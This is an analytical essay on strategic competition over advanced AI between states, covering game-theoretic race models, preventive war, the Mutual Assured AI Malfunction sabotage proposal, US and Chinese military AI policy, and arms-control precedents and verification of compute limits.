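Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse disaster would not make states more careful in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can.

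In his model, AGI is worth V to the state that deploys it first and costs I to build. It stays under control with probability π, and otherwise causes a catastrophe in which each state loses D. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the other expects −(1 − π)D. The D term is the same for both, so it cancels when a state compares them, and going first is better than going second whenever V is above I/π.

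If D is 100, I is 10 and π is 0.5, a state prefers going first to going second once V passes 20, but deploying is better than having no AGI at all only once V passes 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". At a V of 50, for example, the leader expects to lose 35 and the follower 50, so both race to go first even though both would be better off without AGI. If D rises to 1,000, the region runs from 20 to 1,020.

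Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that waits survives, so that waiting is worth 0. Let π now be the chance that a first strike disarms the enemy. Striking makes sense only if the prize is larger than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

With D at 100 and I at 10, the smallest prizes that justify acting are:

| π | Nuclear first strike | Deploying AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
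| 0.5 | 120 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 22 | 11 |

The nuclear column matters even to someone who doubts that AGI is near. If AI made launchers much easier to find, π would rise, and a prize that had been 45 times too small to justify a war could become enough to justify one. But how far the restraint weakens depends on D. If D is 10,000, then even with a 90 per cent chance of success, the prize must be more than 1,100 for war to be worthwhile.

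The AGI column depends on Tan's premise that the loser can't retaliate because the winner will dominate it "across all domains". This assumes the fourth premise of the argument against a deterrent floor, the hardest to establish. A state with submarines at sea could lose the race and still make conquest far too costly. In Tan's model, this would mean giving the loser a share of the prize. With a quarter share and π at 0.5, states would start deploying at 40 instead of 20. The suicide region would disappear only when the share reached about 45 per cent. The ability to strike back might protect a country's territory without giving it nearly that much of the wealth from AGI.

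Tan also compares going first only with going second. The size of the disaster, D, cancels out because the rival will deploy anyway. But if one state's restraint leads the other to hold back, waiting is worth 0, as in the nuclear case, and D matters again.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for this and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research, there is some risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When this risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or restraint can be an equilibrium, and at high levels only restraint can.

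Suppose racing would increase both firms' profits by 5 per cent a year, and keeping pace with safety research would increase them by 2.5 per cent. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 2.5 per cent a year, both firms do better by holding back. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

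The size of the prize for coming first also matters a lot. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. A shared limit on research effort would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4 per cent. Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the difference in risk to the contest for first place, and the rest to each company ignoring the danger its speed creates for the others.

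The 75 per cent comes from a scenario rather than an estimate, so these numbers are not a forecast. But the model helps in judging the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains just as much by going faster.

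### Attacking before the balance shifts

A state that expects to lose an arms race could attack its rival while it still has a chance of winning a war. This differs from a first strike in a crisis because the state may not think its rival is about to attack.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states fight when they could divide whatever is in dispute and avoid the losses of a war. One of his answers is that a rising state can't credibly promise to be generous later, because by then it will be strong enough to break the promise. Powell generalized this in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004), showing that peaceful bargaining breaks down if power shifts so much in one period that the declining state would lose more than the two states together gain by not fighting.

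A simple version shows how this works. Let everything in dispute be worth 1. The declining state would win a war now with probability p1 and a later war with probability p2. War costs it k, and δ is the weight it puts on the future, so with δ at 0.9 the present counts for a tenth. The most its rival can offer is everything today, which is worth 1 − δ. After that, the rival needs to give it only what it could get by fighting, which is p2 − k, or nothing if that is negative. The declining state therefore attacks now if

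p1 − k > (1 − δ) + δ × max(0, p2 − k).

With δ at 0.9 and p1 at 0.5:

| Later chance of winning (p2) | Cost of war (k) | Value of attacking now | Value of the best offer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.325 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Attack |
| 0.45 | 5 | −4.5 | 0.1 | Peace |
| 0.1 | 5 | −4.5 | 0.1 | Peace |

In the last two rows, the war is nuclear and its harm is five times the value of everything in dispute, so the state keeps the peace no matter how fast it is declining.

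The speed of the decline matters more than its total size. If the state's chance of winning falls from 50 to 10 per cent in ten equal yearly steps, the state never has a reason to attack, because each year's loss is small enough for its rival to compensate. With k at 0.2, the rival could not compensate for a fall of more than about 8 percentage points in the first year. A sudden leap in AI is therefore much more dangerous than gradual progress to the same level.

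The formula also assumes that the worst outcome of peace is losing what is in dispute. A government that expects a superintelligent rival to overthrow it may fear something worse. With k at 5, attacking becomes the better choice if the government rates submission below about −5.1, which is about as bad as the nuclear war it would be starting.

History is mildly reassuring about preventive war. Between 1945 and 1949, American leaders knew that their nuclear monopoly would end, and some prominent people urged a preventive war against the Soviet Union. President Truman rejected the idea, even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but that was a single air raid on a country without nuclear weapons.

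Opinions differ on whether competition over AI is likely to lead to war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state gets it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are more doubtful, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine one of them attacking a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research. They think the danger would be much greater if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

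### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Sabotaging a data centre costs much less than a war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose using the threat of sabotage to prevent a monopoly on superintelligence. Any state that bid for dominance would expect its rivals to wreck the project, so no state would try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe three levels of attack: covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical strikes on data centres.

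For the threat to work, a state has to know when a rival's project is becoming dangerous. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state can know this because huge data centres are hard to hide, AI companies are easy to spy on, and rivals could agree to inspections. The data centres are indeed hard to hide, but satellite images don't show whether the chips inside are training a decisive new model or answering customers' questions. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that better algorithms, better chips and training spread over many sites will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary.

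The saboteur also has to choose the right moment. If it attacks early, it acts on suspicion, but if AI has begun to speed up research, waiting for proof might take too long. And sabotage only delays a project. If each attack sets the project back by three months and the saboteur needs five months to prepare the next one, the project still advances by two months in every five. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a delay could still be worthwhile because it would give people more time to make AI safe.

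The most serious objection is the risk of escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes making physical strikes a last resort, agreeing beforehand on which responses are likely, and building data centres away from cities so that a strike would kill few people. These precautions are sensible but don't help if the milder options stop working. If AI companies get much better at keeping intruders out, the only threat left is to fire missiles at a nuclear power's territory. A state might do this because it wrongly believed that a hidden training run was under way.

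MAIM's advocates present it as a counterpart of nuclear deterrence, but only part of it has a threshold. A state's ability to hack a data centre depends on how its AI compares with the AI guarding the centre, so a state that falls behind may lose that option when it needs it most. Its missiles would still reach the building, but it could fire them only if it still had a nuclear deterrent to discourage a devastating response, so MAIM can't replace a secure second strike.

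### What Washington and Beijing are doing

American policy treats military AI as a race. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and set a target of putting the newest models into military use within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI. NATO's seventeen months with Maven suggest that the target will be hard to meet, and meeting it would leave very little time for testing. *Racing to the Precipice* models this trade-off between capability (c) and safety (s).

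American policy on AI in general is less consistent. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet as Rendall and colleagues point out, his administration has repeatedly loosened export controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that really believed the winner would take everything would be unlikely to allow such sales.

China's armed forces want military AI too. The country's 2019 defence white paper said intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and the Communist Party has since included "intelligentized" forces in its plans for the army's centenary in 2027. The Pentagon describes a Chinese concept called multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI helps find weak points in the networks that connect American forces so that Chinese weapons can hit them. Some of these networks also serve nuclear forces, the entanglement Acton warns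 about.

This doesn't show that China is racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were, at least in public. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States have created and promoted the story of such a race almost entirely by themselves. A secret programme would leave little public evidence, though. The United States could also cause the race it fears if Chinese leaders come to believe that the Americans expect to dominate them.

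China has shown some interest in talks. Its officials discussed AI risks with American officials in Geneva in May 2024, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. China has shown much less interest in limits on weapons. It suspended nuclear arms-control talks in July 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. In February 2026, both China and the United States declined to sign a declaration on the responsible use of military AI at a summit in Spain. Neither government seems ready to accept limits on its military AI, though either may be willing to discuss accidents and loss of control, which threaten both countries.

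### Ratios and sufficiency

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a closer precedent for a relative contest than most of the best-known arms-control agreements, which cover nuclear weapons. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The five powers also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. Because battleships fight other battleships, the negotiators had to settle how strong each navy would be compared with the others.

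Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage and got 60. The difference mattered because, by Lanchester's square law, a fleet with 70 per cent as many ships as its opponent has 49 per cent of the fighting strength, and one with 60 per cent has only 36. Japanese planners hoped to wear down the American fleet as it crossed the Pacific. At the ratio they wanted, and with equally good ships, they would have had to sink 30 per cent of it to fight on even terms. At the ratio they got, they would have had to sink 40 per cent. American codebreakers were reading Japan's telegrams and knew that its government would settle for 60. In return for Japan accepting that ratio, the United States promised not to strengthen its bases in the Philippines and Guam.

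The treaty stopped an expensive race in battleships but shifted some of the competition to cruisers. It limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built a lot of them. Many Japanese officers also resented that the treaty fixed their country's place below two others. In December 1934 Japan announced that it would withdraw, and the limits lapsed two years later.

Countries can agree on arms limits without settling who is stronger if each needs only enough weapons to retaliate. In 1972 the United States accepted an agreement that let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based long-range missiles to its own 1,054. The American lead in bombers and warheads per missile made this easier to accept, but the United States also had enough submarines to retaliate whatever the Soviet total was. Even so, Congress demanded equal limits in any later treaty, which suggests that politicians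 may insist on a ratio even when strategists think only a threshold matters.

Sufficiency also makes cheating less dangerous. Suppose a state has 200 launchers and needs 20 to survive. Its rival has 400 warheads, two for each launcher, and each warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying its target. On average 32 launchers survive. If the rival secretly builds 40 more warheads, about 28 survive, and deterrence still holds. But if two equally good forces of 100 drones fight, a side that has secretly added ten wins with 46 left. A treaty on drones would therefore need far stricter inspections than a treaty on warheads, and drones are much easier to hide.

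### What could be counted for AI

Arms-control inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned one of them, the SS-20, and allowed the other, the SS-25. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No existing instrument can show what an AI model would do in a war.

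Inspectors could count the hardware that AI depends on, or the weapons that it guides:

| What to limit | How to check it | What might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Sales records and visits to data centres | Smuggled chips and better algorithms |
| Large training runs | Audits of the biggest computing clusters | Runs split between small sites |
| Interceptors in orbit | Telescopes and radar | Better guidance software |
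| Satellites that track launchers | Telescopes and radar | Better image analysis |
| Submarine-hunting drones | Visits to factories and ports | Converted civilian drones |

*The Closing Window* (2026) favours limits on hardware. It outlines a regime that combines training-compute thresholds, the concentration of AI chips in fewer places, restrictions on research and international verification. As an early step, the United States and China could tell each other where their main AI data centres are. These disclosures would help inspectors, but under MAIM they would also give each country a list of targets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman think arms control is so rare because the openness a state needs to trust an agreement can also make its rival less secure.

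A limit on computing power would have to be a ratio, and the United States and China would find it hard to agree on one. China would object to a freeze because it has far less computing power, while the United States would object to equality. The limit would also become less restrictive as algorithms improved. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model built at the limit in two years could be as capable as one that would need 36 times as much computing power today.

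*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how long a pause in AI development could last while chips keep accumulating. Its test case is Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would stop developing more powerful AI in 2035 and resume in 2040. Inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

Even if both sides obey, their stocks of chips grow during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a state that cheated could advance. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years of the pause, it would need fewer than six. After 18.9 months, the time available to respond would fall below about seven months, at which point the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost twice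 as much, the two states would never sign. If it cost half as much, the agreement could last for 31.8 months, still short of the 60 months intended for Plan A's pause.

These dates depend on assumed payoffs, so the exact months are not reliable. The mechanism is more convincing, and it suggests that a pause should limit the growth of computing power as well as its use. The agreement is also more fragile when the rivals are closely matched. According to Gan, states with equal capabilities can sustain it only if a cheater would need a fairly long lead to gain a decisive advantage. If a few weeks were enough, inspectors could not react in time.

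Tan also warns that reliable inspections could be dangerous near the end of a race. The state that was behind could learn from them that it was about to lose, and might then deploy an unsafe system in desperation. The same inspections would calm both sides while AGI was still far off. He suggests combining them with a promise to share the gains.

Limits on weapons that threaten a state's ability to retaliate avoid some of these problems, because they protect the threshold without restricting AI itself. Todd Harrison estimates that a thousand interceptors in orbit could stop only about one missile from a salvo. If a treaty set the limit at a thousand and one side secretly launched a hundred more, the other could still retaliate. Inspectors could also count interceptors from the ground. Such a treaty would not restrict software that finds launchers in ordinary satellite images, so states would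 still have to rely on tunnels, nets and decoys to protect their launchers.

### Racing, restraint and the uses of a lead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is against a state's own interests, even if it is likely to win. They begin with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, and then change two of them:

| One state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
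|---|---|---|
| Race | 4, revised to 3 | 2, revised to 1 |
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |

They assign a lower value to a mutual race because racing increases several separate risks, including loss of control, misuse and nuclear war. They assign a lower value to racing alone because they doubt that the winner would dominate. They suggest that an AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. Rivals can also steal or sabotage models, which makes a large lead harder to keep.

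Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. By their own numbers, though, a state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If a rival would respond to racing by racing 90 per cent of the time, racing is worth 1.2 on average, and holding back is worth more than that if it brings the rival's chance of racing below 60 per cent. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, but the example shows that a government would have to judge how far its own restraint would influence its rival, which is very hard to learn without trying restraint first.

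Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should stay ahead because a healthy lead would let it use some of that lead for safety when the work became dangerous, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. The race models partly support him. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader with a bigger known lead takes more precautions. In Gan's example, a leader with a six-month lead could stop completely for 12 months before its rival caught up, because the rival had been learning much of what it knew from the leader. But if the rival had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

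A lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to pause and let its lead shrink. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, since it has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would stay under control. They also think Aschenbrenner assumes that China would let the United States finish first without starting a war. The leader would have to pause when its advantage looked most valuable, and trust its estimate of its lead.

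A lead could also deter a conventional war. If American drones could reliably sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, China would have less reason to send one. This strategy, called deterrence by denial, does not require threatening China's nuclear forces. But the satellites and software that can follow ships and mobile air defences in a war over Taiwan can also follow the trucks that carry China's nuclear missiles. The United States could reduce the danger by limiting the systems it builds to hunt submarines and intercept long-range missiles, which it needs much less for defending Taiwan's beaches.
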